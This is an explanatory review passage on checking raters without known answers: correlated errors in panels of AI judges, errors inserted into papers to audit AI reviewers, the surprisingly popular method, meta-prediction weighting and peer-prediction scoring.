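*JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) uses claims known to be true or false to test panels of three AI judges, which accept or reject each claim without looking anything up. The judges were small open models from Meta, Alibaba and Google. Zhou and Lin started with true claims from FEVER, a public fact-checking dataset, and corrupted some of them to make sets of 300 true and 300 corrupted claims. In one set they changed a number, so that one claim gave the release date of the film *Pacific Rim* as July 14, 2013, instead of July 12. In another they changed a name, so that a claim giving Bill Gates's birthday was about Steve Jobs instead. All three judges accepted both claims.

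JuryProbe uses two statistics, both calculated only on corrupted claims. The first is the correlation between two judges' misses, averaged over the three pairs. It is 0 if the judges miss claims independently and 1 if they always miss the same ones. The other, which Zhou and Lin call *lift*, compares how often all three judges miss a claim with how often they would if they erred independently:

lift = q / (p₁p₂p₃)

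*q* is the share of corrupted claims that all three accept, and *p₁*, *p₂* and *p₃* are the shares each accepts. Zhou and Lin calculated the main lift figures only on claims that GPT-4o, a stronger model, had correctly rejected, to avoid counting claims that were too hard.

| | Changed numbers | Changed names |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between judges' misses | 0.402 | 0.368 |
| All three judges accepted the corrupted claim | 15.9% | 3.1% |
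| Expected if errors were independent | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Lift | 3.13 | 18.13 |
| Majority accepted a corrupted claim | 42.7% | 11.9% |
| Majority accepted a true claim | 58.1% | 63.9% |

Unanimous mistakes about names were 18 times as common as they would be if mistakes were independent, but there were only about nine of them. Unanimous mistakes about numbers were the more serious problem because they were five times as frequent as those about names, although they exceeded the rate expected under independence by a smaller factor.

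JuryProbe classifies a panel as high-risk if the correlation is above 0.15, the lift is above 1.5, and the result is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.05). To calculate p, it shuffles each judge's misses among the claims 3,000 times and counts how often the shuffled panel makes at least as many unanimous mistakes as the real one. Zhou and Lin chose these thresholds from early results on changed numbers and kept them fixed. They split each set of claims in half ten times, using one half to assess the panel and the other to test what followed from that assessment. The panel was classified as high-risk every time, on both numbers and names.

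If the panel is high-risk, the same judges recheck every claim their majority accepted, this time with a trusted reference. Claims the majority rejected stay rejected. This cut the acceptance of corrupted claims to zero in both sets, but the judges still accepted only 58% and 64% of the true claims because nobody reconsidered the ones they had wrongly rejected. Giving them references for every claim let them accept all the true claims and none of the corrupted ones, but took about two to two and a half times as many checks. Rechecking only the claims on which the judges disagreed left every unanimous mistake uncorrected.

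Since a high-risk result always leads to checking all accepted claims, the probe is useful only for showing when those checks are unnecessary. Zhou and Lin tested this use with claims that contradict themselves, which the judges usually caught. None of the ten splits gave a high-risk result. Skipping the checks removed the need for references on about 28% of claims and raised the acceptance of corrupted claims only from 0.9% to 1.3%.

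The rule would miss an uninformed pool that guesses. Three judges who each accept half of the corrupted claims at random have a correlation near 0 and a lift near 1, so they would not count as high-risk. Three judges who accept everything would also not count as high-risk, because their lift is exactly 1. The plain error rates are more useful here. On an equal mix of true claims and claims with changed numbers, the majority was right about 58% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

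A panel of larger models, with 27 to 72 billion parameters, unanimously accepted 21 of 190 false scientific claims, compared with 10 for the small models. When Zhou and Lin gave the small models text from a simple search instead of trusted references, the share of false claims that a majority accepted still fell from 21% to about 2%, but the share of true claims accepted also fell, from 60% to about 30%.

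Zhou and Lin state that the method does not guarantee any particular error rate and that a panel without the high-risk label may still be unsafe. They tested it on short factual claims, and the only panel it consistently cleared was judging claims they had constructed for the test. They have not shown that it can identify a trustworthy panel on natural material.

### Errors inserted into real papers

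It is easy to corrupt a claim that is known to be true. This also works on a long document that nobody has fully checked, because the organiser only has to know what has changed.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, used an AI model to insert 357 errors into 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors included faulty mathematics, wrong numbers, misstatements about sources, and general problems such as contradictions, and they ranged from subtle to blatant. For example, one paper reported a 200-fold speed-up that cut 13 hours to 4 minutes, and the altered copy said 6 minutes. The papers came out after the tested models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the originals.

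The reviewing systems varied widely in how many errors they found. Given the same one-sentence instruction, three leading models of the time found 60%, 37% and 12% of the errors in the astrophysics papers. Two small models that other researchers had trained specifically to review papers found less than 3% in either field.

Scores also varied by type of error. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 found 80% of the numerical errors in astrophysics papers but only 18% of the errors about sources. In machine-learning papers, it found 58% of the source errors, probably in part because it knew that literature better. A system called Skepthical, which retrieves and reads the cited papers, found about half of the source errors in each field. An organiser who tested GPT-5.5 only on machine-learning papers, or only on numerical errors, would have badly overestimated how well it reviews astrophysics papers.

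A test made up only of errors would reward a reviewer who objects to everything, so Zubeldia and colleagues also had the systems review unaltered copies. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the objections to these copies were clearly false. But among the leading systems, 30% of the objections to the mathematics were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

Three AI judges decided whether each review had found the inserted errors. They had a record of every inserted error, and the correlations between their verdicts were 0.90 to 0.93. Three AI judges also decided whether general objections to the unaltered papers were justified. They had the full paper but no list of its real faults, and the correlations were only 0.32 to 0.58. The second task is harder in other ways too, so the missing list may not explain the whole difference. Even so, the detection rates are more reliable than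 the rates of false objections. Judges who have a record of the errors can still agree on a wrong verdict, and a human checked their verdicts on only one paper.

### Whether the test resembles the real questions

A rater's test score is useful only if it predicts performance on the questions that matter. Colson and Cooke warn against general-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, because experts do no better on them than non-experts and the scores don't predict how well experts judge questions in their own field. Technical questions can work better. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* describes an experiment at a technical training institution in which teachers beat students on both of the classical model's scores.

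The seed question that best matches the real one is usually about the same quantity at another time. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) tested experts on past changes in food prices before asking them about future ones. Even then, someone who understands ordinary price movements may not understand the effects of leaving a trade bloc. In the Great Lakes study, the seed questions were about actual fishing, but many of the real questions were about what fishing would have been like if ships had never brought in foreign species, which nobody can ever observe.

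Raters can pass a test with known answers and still miss errors of a kind it didn't include. In JuryProbe, a panel passed a test on self-contradictory claims. When Zhou and Lin corrupted claims by changing numbers instead, the panel accepted 43% of the corrupted claims. A new probe detected the change, but it needed new claims with known answers.

Known answers may run out. Jain and colleagues expect experts to find it increasingly hard to provide reliable labels as AI improves, and suggest that some areas, such as moral reasoning, may already lack them. If no available expert can assess an AI system's work, nobody can write a test question of the same kind and difficulty, and the organiser has to rely on substitutes.

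Inserting errors works for the widest range of material, because it can provide some known answers even when nobody fully understands the work. It also gives a rough estimate of how many genuine errors reviewers miss. If reviewers find 60 of 100 inserted errors and 12 genuine ones, and both kinds are equally easy to find, there were about 20 genuine errors and 8 remain. If reviewers find genuine errors only half as often as inserted ones, there were about 40 and 28 remain. The second case may be more realistic for advanced work, because people can only insert errors they can think of, and a false assumption that runs through an entire argument is hard to create with one edit.

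Raters cannot look up the answers to questions that later events will settle. In the Great Lakes study, the true values appeared in government reports after the experts had answered. The drawback is that the scores come late, and a rater may have changed by then. The workers in Jain and colleagues' study improved from 75.1% to 82.7% with practice between two rounds of testing, and developers often replace AI judges. Events will also never settle many questions about AI outputs, such as whether a proof is valid.

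The third substitute is a set of slightly easier questions that experts can still answer. Even if accuracy falls steadily from 90% to 80% to 70% as the questions get harder, it may not be close to 60% at the next level. Accuracy can fall far below chance, as it did on the question that only 19% of Jones and colleagues' students got right. Easier questions are therefore better for ruling raters out than for approving them. Someone who cannot find a blatant error in a short proof is unlikely to find a subtle one in a long proof, but finding the blatant error is little evidence that a rater could find the subtle one.

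## Asking raters to predict each other's answers

People who know an uncommon fact often know that it is uncommon. Someone who has learned that the capital of Pennsylvania is Harrisburg can guess that many others will say Philadelphia. A vote doesn't record that guess, but an organiser can collect it by asking each rater what share of the others will choose each answer. This method needs no test questions and can work on a single question, whereas methods based on agreement need many.

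Prelec introduced the idea in 2004 with the *Bayesian Truth Serum*, a way of scoring answers that nobody can check, such as whether someone in a drug trial drank alcohol. Each rater answers the question and predicts how the others will answer. Raters earn points for accurate predictions and for choosing an answer that turns out to be more common than the pool predicted:

score for an answer = ln(actual share / predicted share)

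If 33% of raters choose an answer and the pool predicted that 19% would, those who chose it score about 0.55. The other 67% chose an answer that the pool predicted 81% would choose, so they score about −0.19. In theory, raters do best by answering honestly if everyone else does too. In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, Lehmann (2025) found the evidence for such payment schemes sparse and weak, partly because respondents struggle to understand them.

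*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses the same comparison to choose an answer. Its *surprisingly popular* method selects the answer that gets more votes than raters predicted, even if most raters voted for the other one.

### The Philadelphia question

Most people surveyed at MIT said yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. They expected nearly everyone to agree with them, while those who said no expected to be in the minority. The average prediction for "yes" was therefore higher than the actual share, so the method selected "no", which is correct. Most people also said that Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. This time the share who said yes was higher than predicted, so the method kept the majority's answer, which was right.

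To explain why this works, Prelec and colleagues imagine two possible worlds. In the actual world, Philadelphia is not the capital and 60% of people say that it is. In the other, it is the capital and 90% say so. Raters know both percentages but not which world they live in, so their predictions fall between 60% and 90%. The actual share is 60%, so fewer people answer "yes" than predicted.

A second version of the example adds the raters' confidence. Two-thirds of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 20 out of 21 would if it were. Before drawing on any private knowledge, everyone puts the odds that it is the capital at 7 to 5. By Bayes' rule, someone who votes yes should then be two-thirds sure of being right, and should predict a "yes" share of

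(2/3)(20/21) + (1/3)(2/3) = 6/7

or about 86%. Someone who votes no should be five-sixths sure and predict 5/7, or about 71%. The average prediction is 81%, but only 67% vote yes.

For Columbia, the researchers chose numbers that produce the same votes and confidence, but here "yes" is correct. The "yes" voters predict 50% and the "no" voters 25%, so the average prediction is 42% and "yes" wins. Since the predictions are the only responses that differ between the two questions, no method that uses only votes and confidence could get both right.

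### What raters must know about one another

The theorem behind the method covers questions with two options. If at least some raters vote for the wrong answer, raters will on average underestimate the right answer's share of the votes. This follows because an answer gets more votes in the world where it is right than in the world where it is wrong. Each rater's prediction for the right answer is a weighted average of its shares in those two worlds, so it can't exceed the actual share, and it is lower unless the rater is certain of the right answer.

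This proof assumes that the pool is large enough that luck doesn't affect the vote shares, and that the raters' private evidence is independent once the right answer is fixed. It also assumes that raters use Bayes' rule, vote accordingly and report their predictions honestly. The most demanding assumption is that they all know how plausible each answer is before seeing any private evidence, and how people would vote whichever answer is right. Someone who thinks Philadelphia is the capital must know that a third of people would say otherwise if it weren't, which is close to knowing how many people have heard of Harrisburg.

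Real raters don't know this precisely, but cruder predictions can be good enough. Suppose each rater predicts only the vote in the world they think more likely. The "yes" voters then predict that 95% will vote "yes", and the "no" voters predict 67%. The average prediction is 86%, so the method still selects "no".

Raters who have no idea how others will vote may predict 50%. Prelec and colleagues point out that such answers move the result towards the majority's choice by weakening the method's correction, but don't reverse its direction. Enough of them can still cancel it. If half of the raters on each side of the Philadelphia question predicted 50%, the average predicted "yes" vote would fall from 81% to 65%, and the incorrect "yes" would win.

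The "right answer" in the theorem is the one the raters' evidence best supports. If that evidence is misleading, the method will select the wrong answer even when all the assumptions hold.

With more than two options, several answers can beat their predictions, so the method uses a longer formula. Let *x_k* be the share of raters who choose answer *k*, and let *m(i|k)* be the share that those raters predict for answer *i*. The score of *k* is

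V_k = x_k Σ_i m(i|k) / m(k|i)

and the highest score wins. Applied to the two answers about Philadelphia, it gives 2 for "no" and 0.8 for "yes". The first is 2.5 times the second, which is also how much more probability the "no" voters give to the truth (five-sixths compared with one-third). So under the theorem's assumptions, the formula identifies the best-informed group of voters as well as the right answer. It assumes that those who choose an answer believe in it more strongly than anyone else does.

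### When nobody knows

Suppose 70% of an uninformed pool choose A because it sounds more familiar, and would do so whether or not A is right. If the raters understand this, they all predict that 70% will choose A. The predicted share then matches the actual share, so neither answer is surprisingly popular. When votes are split, such a match is therefore a warning that the pool may know nothing. This doesn't apply when nearly everyone gives the same answer, because people who all know that Paris is the capital of France will also predict near-unanimity.

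Raters who know nothing about the question may also misjudge one another. Suppose again that 70% choose A, but the A-voters predict 75% for A and the B-voters predict 40%. The average prediction is

0.7 × 75% + 0.3 × 40% = 64.5%

so A beats its prediction by 5.5 percentage points, although nobody knows anything. If the B-voters had predicted 60% instead, the average would have been 70.5% and B would have won.

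| Pool | Chose A | A-voters' prediction for A | B-voters' prediction for A | Average prediction | Answer selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia model (A is "yes") | 67% | 86% | 71% | 81% | B, correctly |
| Columbia model (A is "yes") | 67% | 50% | 25% | 42% | A, correctly |
| Guessers who predict the vote correctly | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | Neither |
| Guessers who misjudge the vote | 70% | 75% | 40% | 64.5% | A |
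| The same, with a different error by B-voters | 70% | 75% | 60% | 70.5% | B |
| A minority that believes a myth | 80% | 95% | 90% | 94% | B, wrongly |

Such errors are common because people tend to expect others to answer as they do, which psychologists call the *false-consensus effect*. McCoy and Prelec describe an experiment in which researchers asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a sign that said "Repent". About half said they would, and they predicted that 61% of other students would too. Those who refused predicted 30%. The average prediction is about 45%, so "yes" is surprisingly popular by about 5 points, on a question about personal willingness that has no right answer. (Predicting that others are like oneself can be reasonable, since one's own answer is some evidence about other people.)

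This effect often favours the majority. If a share *x* of the pool chooses A, and both sides predict that a share *c* will agree with them, A beats its prediction by

(1 − c)(2x − 1)

which is positive whenever A has the majority and *c* is below 100%. Take the eleven people who voted 7 to 4 on the counter question without knowing any digital electronics. If everyone expected 65% of the group to agree with them, the winning answer would beat its prediction by about 10 points. The organiser would then have a second reason to trust a vote that contains no information.

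The method can only reject the majority's answer if the two sides make different kinds of predictions. Usually the minority knows that it is a minority, and the majority underestimates how many people disagree. Experts can produce that pattern, but so can people who believe a myth. The method selects a myth in the last row of the table, where 20% of the pool believe a false story that they know most people reject, and the other 80% have barely heard of it.

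In a small pool, the gap between actual and predicted shares is noisy. If 30 raters are guessing, each with a 70% chance of choosing A, and they correctly predict that share, the actual share will typically still differ from 70% by about 8 points. The method will nearly always select an answer, so the organiser needs a minimum gap before treating the result as evidence. For a gap of 5.5 points to be twice the typical error, the pool would need about 280 raters. A larger pool doesn't remove gaps caused by false consensus, since those are not random.

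### The original experiments

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 two-way judgments. Three groups totaling 116 people said whether the largest city in each of the 50 US states is its capital. Another 39 people, recruited online, answered 80 true/false trivia questions, and 25 dermatologists judged from 80 photographs whether skin lesions were benign or malignant. In the last two studies, 20 art professionals and 20 graduate students without art training estimated the prices of 90 modern artworks.

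Across all of these, the method made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. Where the researchers also measured confidence, it made 24% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence. The gain over the majority vote was largest on state capitals (48% fewer errors) and much smaller on trivia (14% fewer).

Raters' predictions help explain the difference. On 81% of the trivia questions, the average prediction was between 40% and 60%, compared with 22% of the items in the other studies. The method can rarely overturn a majority when predictions are that close to even. There were many mistaken majorities to overturn, because the researchers had chosen the trivia so that the majority would be wrong about as often as right.

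The art studies show a different use. Most people rightly assume that expensive works are rare, so they choose a low price when unsure. A vote counts this shared background knowledge once for every person who applies it. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of saying that it cost more than $30,000, but a majority of the professionals said so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%. This corrects a known bias toward low prices, but it helps only if raters are at least somewhat more likely to choose a high price for expensive works. That tendency was detectable in 14 of the 20 professionals but only 5 of the 20 students.

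State capitals are an unusually favourable test. Better-informed people can easily foresee that others will mistake the largest city for the capital. The largest city is the capital in only 17 of the 50 states, so someone who answered "no" every time would get 33 right. In later data from 89 people, the majority was wrong on 24 states and the surprisingly popular method on 7, so the method recovered knowledge beyond that simple rule.

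### Football, elections and basketball

The original studies used questions whose answers someone could already know, but nobody can know the result of a future game. In *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games*, Lee, Danileiko and Vi (2018) asked 100 online workers each week to predict the results of American football games, 256 games in all. The main analysis used only those who called themselves extremely knowledgeable, an average of 18 a week.

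At first the method seemed to predict 174 games correctly, slightly more than a majority vote did. *Corrigendum for “Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method”* corrected a coding error and lowered the figure to 170. A majority vote among the same self-described experts got 172.5, with ties counting as half. The method did much worse when the researchers included all the workers.

The method depends on workers predicting each other's answers, which they did poorly. Even among the most knowledgeable, the correlation between predicted and actual agreement was only about 0.3. The gap between an answer's actual and predicted popularity could also be tiny. In a game between Cleveland and Pittsburgh, 22% chose Cleveland and the average prediction was 20%, so the method selected Cleveland, which lost. The gap was much larger in the original experiments when people were asked whether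 Seattle is the capital of Washington (the capital is Olympia). There 68% said yes and the average prediction was 89%, a gap of 21 points, and many of those who said no expected fewer than 10% to agree with them.

Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, ran three further tests. Students predicted football games, online workers predicted the 2018 American midterm elections, and a third group, recruited mostly from online forums about basketball and sports betting, predicted basketball games. Everyone also took a quiz on the subject. The table gives the number of correct predictions:

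| Raters | Contests | Majority vote | Weighted by confidence | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football, all students | 216 | 116.5 | 120 | 111 |
| Football, top quiz scorers | 216 | 127.5 | 129 | 130 |
| Elections, all workers | 110 | 87 | 87.5 | 88 |
| Elections, self-described experts | 110 | 85 | 84 | 79 |
| Elections, top quiz scorers | 110 | 87.5 | 88 | 91 |
| Basketball, all participants | 465 | 306.5 | 304.5 | 313 |

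The method came first in all three groups that the quizzes suggested were knowledgeable, but it beat the next best method by only one football game, three elections and 6.5 basketball games. These margins are small enough to be luck. Among all the football students, whose individual predictions were right 53% of the time, the method did worse than either alternative. A statistical forecast from the website FiveThirtyEight beat it in every case.

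Rutchick and colleagues used a quiz to identify their experts. This matters to an organiser who wants to know whether a pool contains experts, because the predictions did not replace the quiz. The method did badly when it relied on people's own claims to expertise instead.

### Picking out the experts

Predictions of others can also help an organiser decide how much weight to give each rater. Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020), in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, asked raters for the probability that a statement is true (*P*) and for the average probability that others would give (*M*). Each rater's weight is

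w_i = |P_i − M_i| / Σ_j |P_j − M_j|

In their model, raters without private information believe what they expect everyone else to believe, so *P* equals *M* and their weight is zero. Raters get more weight the further their private evidence moves them from the common starting point. Suppose two raters give a statement a 60% chance and expect an average of 60%, while a third gives it 10% and also expects 60%. The third rater gets all the weight, so the combined forecast is 10% instead of the simple average of 43%. This works very well if the third rater knows a decisive fact, but very badly if the third rater is a crank.

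Martinie and colleagues tested the weights on 500 true/false science statements at five levels of difficulty, from first grade to the end of high school. They analysed data from 459 online workers, who each judged 100 statements, and scored the combined forecasts from 0 to 100. They moved forecasts away from 50%, because averages tend to be too cautious. With this adjustment, their method beat a simple average by 6.6 points and a similarly adjusted average by 6.2 points. The advantage was about 9 points on the hardest statements, but on the easiest it was too small to distinguish from chance when both methods were adjusted. This fits the idea that the weights help when only some raters know the answer.

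On a set of college basketball forecasts, the weights did not significantly improve on the other methods. Martinie and colleagues suggest that this pool contained no experts. The weights would not have shown this, because they always add up to 1 as long as anyone's *P* and *M* differ. The unscaled differences between *P* and *M* are more useful. If they are all close to zero, no rater is claiming to know something that the others don't. Large differences are harder to interpret, since they may come from private knowledge, a private misconception or careless answers.

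*The Power of Meta-Prediction Accuracy* (Zhang, Jahani and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule that is easier to explain. The rule splits the raters by their answer and selects the answer of the group that better predicted the whole pool's average probability. If the pool's average for "true" is 60%, and the raters who answered "false" predicted 55% while those who answered "true" predicted 75%, the rule selects "false".

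They tested the rule on the science statements and on the later data on state capitals, which come from *Hidden Experts in the Crowd* (Wilkening, Martinie and Howe, 2022). The rule was wrong on 2 of the 50 capitals. On the 500 science statements it was wrong on 79, compared with 81 for the surprisingly popular method and 114 for a majority vote. People who answered correctly also tended to predict others' answers better, but less consistently on harder statements. This pattern held for 94 of the 100 statements at the easiest level and 72 of the 100 at the hardest.

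Zhang and colleagues prove that their rule works in large groups if people with the right answer also predict others' answers better. There is no reason to expect this in an uninformed pool. One side will still predict better, and it will often be the majority, because people who assume that others agree with them make more accurate predictions when most others do. In the earlier example, the predictions of the 70% who chose A were off by 5 points, and those of the 30% who chose B were off by 30.

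### A model for several questions

McCoy and Prelec turned the two-worlds idea into a statistical model that estimates how likely each answer is to be right. For every question, the model estimates how people would vote if each answer were correct, and it allows for errors in both votes and predictions. It requires only that evidence for an answer be more common when that answer is correct than when it isn't, so most raters don't have to be right.

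With several questions, the model can also estimate each rater's expertise, *I*, on a scale from 0 to 1. If an ordinary rater has probability *p* of receiving evidence for the right answer, an expert's probability is

p + I(1 − p)

When *p* is 0.4, a rater with an expertise of 0.5 has a 0.7 probability of receiving the right evidence, and a rater with an expertise of 1 always receives it.

On the 490 judgments from the original experiments, the single-question version made 27% fewer errors than a majority vote and gave answers very similar to the surprisingly popular method's. Using several questions at once improved the results further, mainly in two of the state-capital studies. The estimates of expertise correlated at 0.79 with the raters' actual accuracy. A version of cultural consensus theory, which uses only votes, reached 0.74, so the predictions improved the ranking of raters only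 slightly.

The predictions did make the answers more dependable. Cultural consensus theory had benefited from every question having the same form, with "true" always meaning, for instance, that the largest city was the capital. When McCoy and Prelec reversed the coding of half the questions, its accuracy fell to about chance in four of the seven studies, while their own model's accuracy hardly changed. But without the predictions, their model gave nearly the same results as a majority vote.

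The expertise estimates can't show that a whole pool is uninformed, because they measure how much better a rater is than the ordinary rater on the same question. A rater with zero expertise could be right 80% of the time on easy questions and 10% of the time on hard ones. The model also assumes that votes carry some information about the right answer, but an organiser who doubts the pool needs to find out whether they do.

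### Where an expert minority shows up

The method is most convincing on factual questions where a few people know the answer for certain and know the mistake everyone else will make. On these questions, a gap as large as the one for Seattle, with a minority that expects to be outvoted, is good evidence that someone knows the answer. The method is less useful for forecasts, because even well-informed people rarely have a decisive fact that others lack.

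The method is also a poor fit for many judgments of AI outputs. A specialist who spots a subtle error in a long proof may not know whether other reviewers will spot it, and reviewers who miss it may not realise there was an error to find. If they all predict an even split, the method returns the majority's answer. The method has also failed when the raters were language models, which is a problem for panels of AI judges.

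Before using predictions to check whether raters know the answer, an organiser could add questions that nobody in the pool could answer, such as which of two invented drugs has more side effects, and measure the gaps between predicted and actual answers. If those gaps are 10 points, a 10-point gap on a real question is no evidence that any rater knows the answer.

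## Scoring raters by peer prediction

Under *peer prediction*, each rater gives only their own answer, and the organiser scores it by how well it predicts another rater's answer. Raters don't have to predict one another. Economists developed these scores to pay people for careful, honest work that nobody can check. An organiser can also use them to test whether a pool of raters has any knowledge to report.

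The crudest version pays two raters whenever they give the same answer. A 2004 computer game labelled images this way, giving points to two players who typed the same word. Lehmann points out that this discourages answers that need specialist knowledge. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx is better off typing just "lynx", because the other player is unlikely to know the species.

### Making unusual answers worth reporting

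In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) devised a score that removes this penalty on unusual answers. In their example, half of all products are good and half are poor. Buyers like a good product 85% of the time and a poor one 45% of the time. A buyer who dislikes a product should still expect a 54% chance that the next buyer will like it. If the organiser paid buyers for agreeing with the next buyer, this buyer would expect to earn more by falsely reporting that they liked the product.

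Instead, the organiser turns each report into a forecast of another buyer's report. "Dislike" becomes a forecast that the other buyer has a 54% chance of liking the product, and "like" becomes a forecast of 71%. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what the other buyer said. By the paper's calculation, a buyer who disliked the product scores −0.69 on average for saying so and −0.75 for claiming to have liked it. The buyer doesn't need to do these calculations but must trust that the organiser has done them.

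Honesty is then a *Nash equilibrium*, a pattern of behaviour in which nobody can gain by being the only one to change. In another equilibrium, all buyers say "like" regardless of their experience and each scores −0.34, while honest buyers average −0.63. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) note in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* that honesty is typically not the equilibrium with the highest scores under the original method.

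The organiser also has to know how often buyers like good and poor products, and the buyers must believe the same figures. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating these figures from past ratings. That may work for a shop with years of reviews, but an organiser who doubts that the raters can tell good products from poor ones can't assume in advance how accurately they do so.

### Agreement on the same item and on different items

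Later schemes avoid these figures by comparing answers across several items. Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed one in 2013 for questions with two answers, and Shnayder and colleagues extended it to more answers in 2016. For two raters, the score is

score = agreement on the same item − agreement on different items

The score for a pair of raters is how often they give the same answer to the same question, minus how often one rater's answer to one question matches the other's answer to a different question. Two raters who approve nearly everything will match often in both cases, so the subtraction removes agreement that comes from habit.

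Suppose raters choose between a first and a second answer. Each answer is correct half the time, and the longer one comes first half the time, whether or not it is correct.

| Two raters who | Agree on the same item | Agree on different items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are each right 80% of the time, independently | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Guess independently | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Always choose the first answer | 100% | 100% | 0 |
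| Always choose the longer answer | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Each choose the longer answer 80% of the time, independently | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Differ completely: one is always right, the other guesses | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The score detects raters who guess independently and raters who give the same answer to everything, but it fails badly when raters rely on the same cue. Two raters who respond only to length get the highest score possible here, nearly three times that of two raters who are usually right. If the length-following pair is less consistent, it can get the same score as the informed pair.

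In this balanced setting, the score is half the correlation between the two raters' answers. It therefore provides no evidence of competence beyond what methods based on patterns of agreement provide, and it fails in the same cases. With 100 items, a pair of guessers will typically score about 0.05 above or below zero by luck, so small positive scores mean little. Peer prediction does, however, give raters a reason to make an effort, if the payments reward the right thing.

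### Why reports alone cannot identify the wanted signal

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) prove in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that no formula can guarantee to reward knowledge more than length if it uses only the raters' reports and must work without knowing in advance how those reports are distributed.

The main example is a class in which students grade one another's essays. Judging an essay's quality takes effort, but anyone can see its length, formatting and obvious grammatical mistakes at a glance. Students who all rely on these features will agree almost perfectly, even if the features are unrelated to quality.

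To prove this, take any scheme and two features of essays, and suppose the scheme rewards students at least as well for reporting the first feature as for reporting the second. Suppose also that a teacher wants to know about the second feature, but the students all report the first. The scheme receives the same reports as it would in a class where the teacher wanted the first, so it gives the same rewards. The students therefore do at least as well as they would by reporting what the teacher asked for, and strictly better if the first feature takes no effort to observe and the second does.

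The theorem shows only that every such scheme fails in some settings. If students disagreed about which essays were elegant but largely agreed about which were correct, reporting correctness could score higher than reporting elegance. But an organiser would have to know that the wanted signal produces more agreement than any irrelevant one, and can seldom learn this from the reports.

A finer grading scale doesn't help. With *k* equally common grades, students who all report the same effortless signal score 1 − 1/*k* under the same-item-minus-different-item formula, which is 0.5 with two grades and 0.8 with five. Students whose judgments of quality contain any error score lower.

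### Why occasional checks do better alone

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown then suppose that the organiser can get trusted evaluations of some items, for example from a teaching assistant. They compare two ways of using these evaluations. One plan rewards raters for agreeing with the assistant on the checked items and uses peer prediction on the rest. A simpler plan also rewards agreement on the checked items but pays a fixed amount for the others. For all the schemes they examine, the simpler plan needs no more checks than the combined one and gives raters a stronger reason to be honest.

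An example with the raters in the table shows why. Suppose the trusted evaluator is always right, and a rater finds careful work worth the effort only if it earns more than 0.03 extra points per item. On a checked item, the same formula gives a careful rater 0.3 points on average (80% agreement minus 50%) and gives a rater who follows length 0. If pay for unchecked items is fixed, careful work is worth the effort once the organiser checks more than 10% of items, whatever the other raters do.

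If the organiser uses peer prediction on the unchecked items, a careful pool earns 0.18 points on each, and a pool that follows length earns 0.5. The checks must now outweigh this difference, so careful work earns the pool more only once the organiser checks about 56% of the items.

This comparison sets a demanding standard for peer prediction, because honesty must earn raters at least as much as any other equilibrium. In this example, if raters already expect one another to be careful, each gains from careful work even without checks. The result therefore matters most when raters can discover the cue that earns them more and settle on it together. The comparison also counts only checking as a burden on the organiser and assumes that awarding points is not one, as with grades. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown report that the fixed-pay plan worked well over three years in a large class.

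An organiser who wants to know whether anyone in a pool is competent can treat the checked items as test questions. Like other test questions, they are available only where someone can evaluate them reliably.

### Paying for what quick raters miss

Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, reply that an organiser can separate knowledge from signals that take little effort to get by collecting both. Asked which US state is closest to Africa, most people say Florida, but the answer is Maine. Someone who knows this can also guess that others will say Florida. The organiser therefore lets raters report both their own answer and what a less informed person would say, and pays separately for each level of information. At the higher level, the organiser pays only for what an answer adds to the reports that took less effort.

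In the length example, the organiser would group the items by whether the longer answer comes first or second, and calculate the score within each group. Two raters who always choose the longer answer now agree on every item and also across different items in the same group, so their score falls from 0.5 to 0. The two raters who are each right 80% of the time still score 0.18, because their agreement doesn't depend on length.

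In the paper's example, ten people grade essays. Each can report an essay's length perfectly, the quality of its writing with 90% accuracy and the quality of its content with 70% accuracy, but well-written essays usually have good content too. Kong and Schoenebeck measure how much information two graders' reports share, on a scale where 0 means that the reports are unrelated. A grader who judges all three features shares 0.9305 with another who does the same. A grader who skips the content shares 0.9190, so a scheme that paid for total shared information would pay only about 1% more for judging the content as well.

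Once the organiser has accounted for length and writing, the careful grader shares 0.0115 of information about content, nearly three times the less careful grader's 0.0041, but both amounts are tiny. To make careful grading worthwhile for the two graders who find it easiest, the organiser has to multiply the information about content by 424 and the information about writing by only 0.56. In practice, the organiser would have to estimate these amounts from a limited number of reports. An error of 0.005 in the content estimate would change a grader's pay by about 2 points, and careful work earns 5 points in total.

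The scheme depends on the assumption that people with more expertise, or who make more effort, know what those with less would say. This is plausible in the Florida example but less so for a subtle error in a proof. At least two raters must also do the most demanding work so that their reports can be compared. One version of the scheme requires the organiser to know how the levels of information are related. Another estimates this from the reports, but its analysis assumes an unlimited number of items.

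Kong and Schoenebeck acknowledge that less careful raters could defeat the scheme by agreeing to report something a careful rater would never think of, such as the third letter of the third word. They had not tested the scheme on people.

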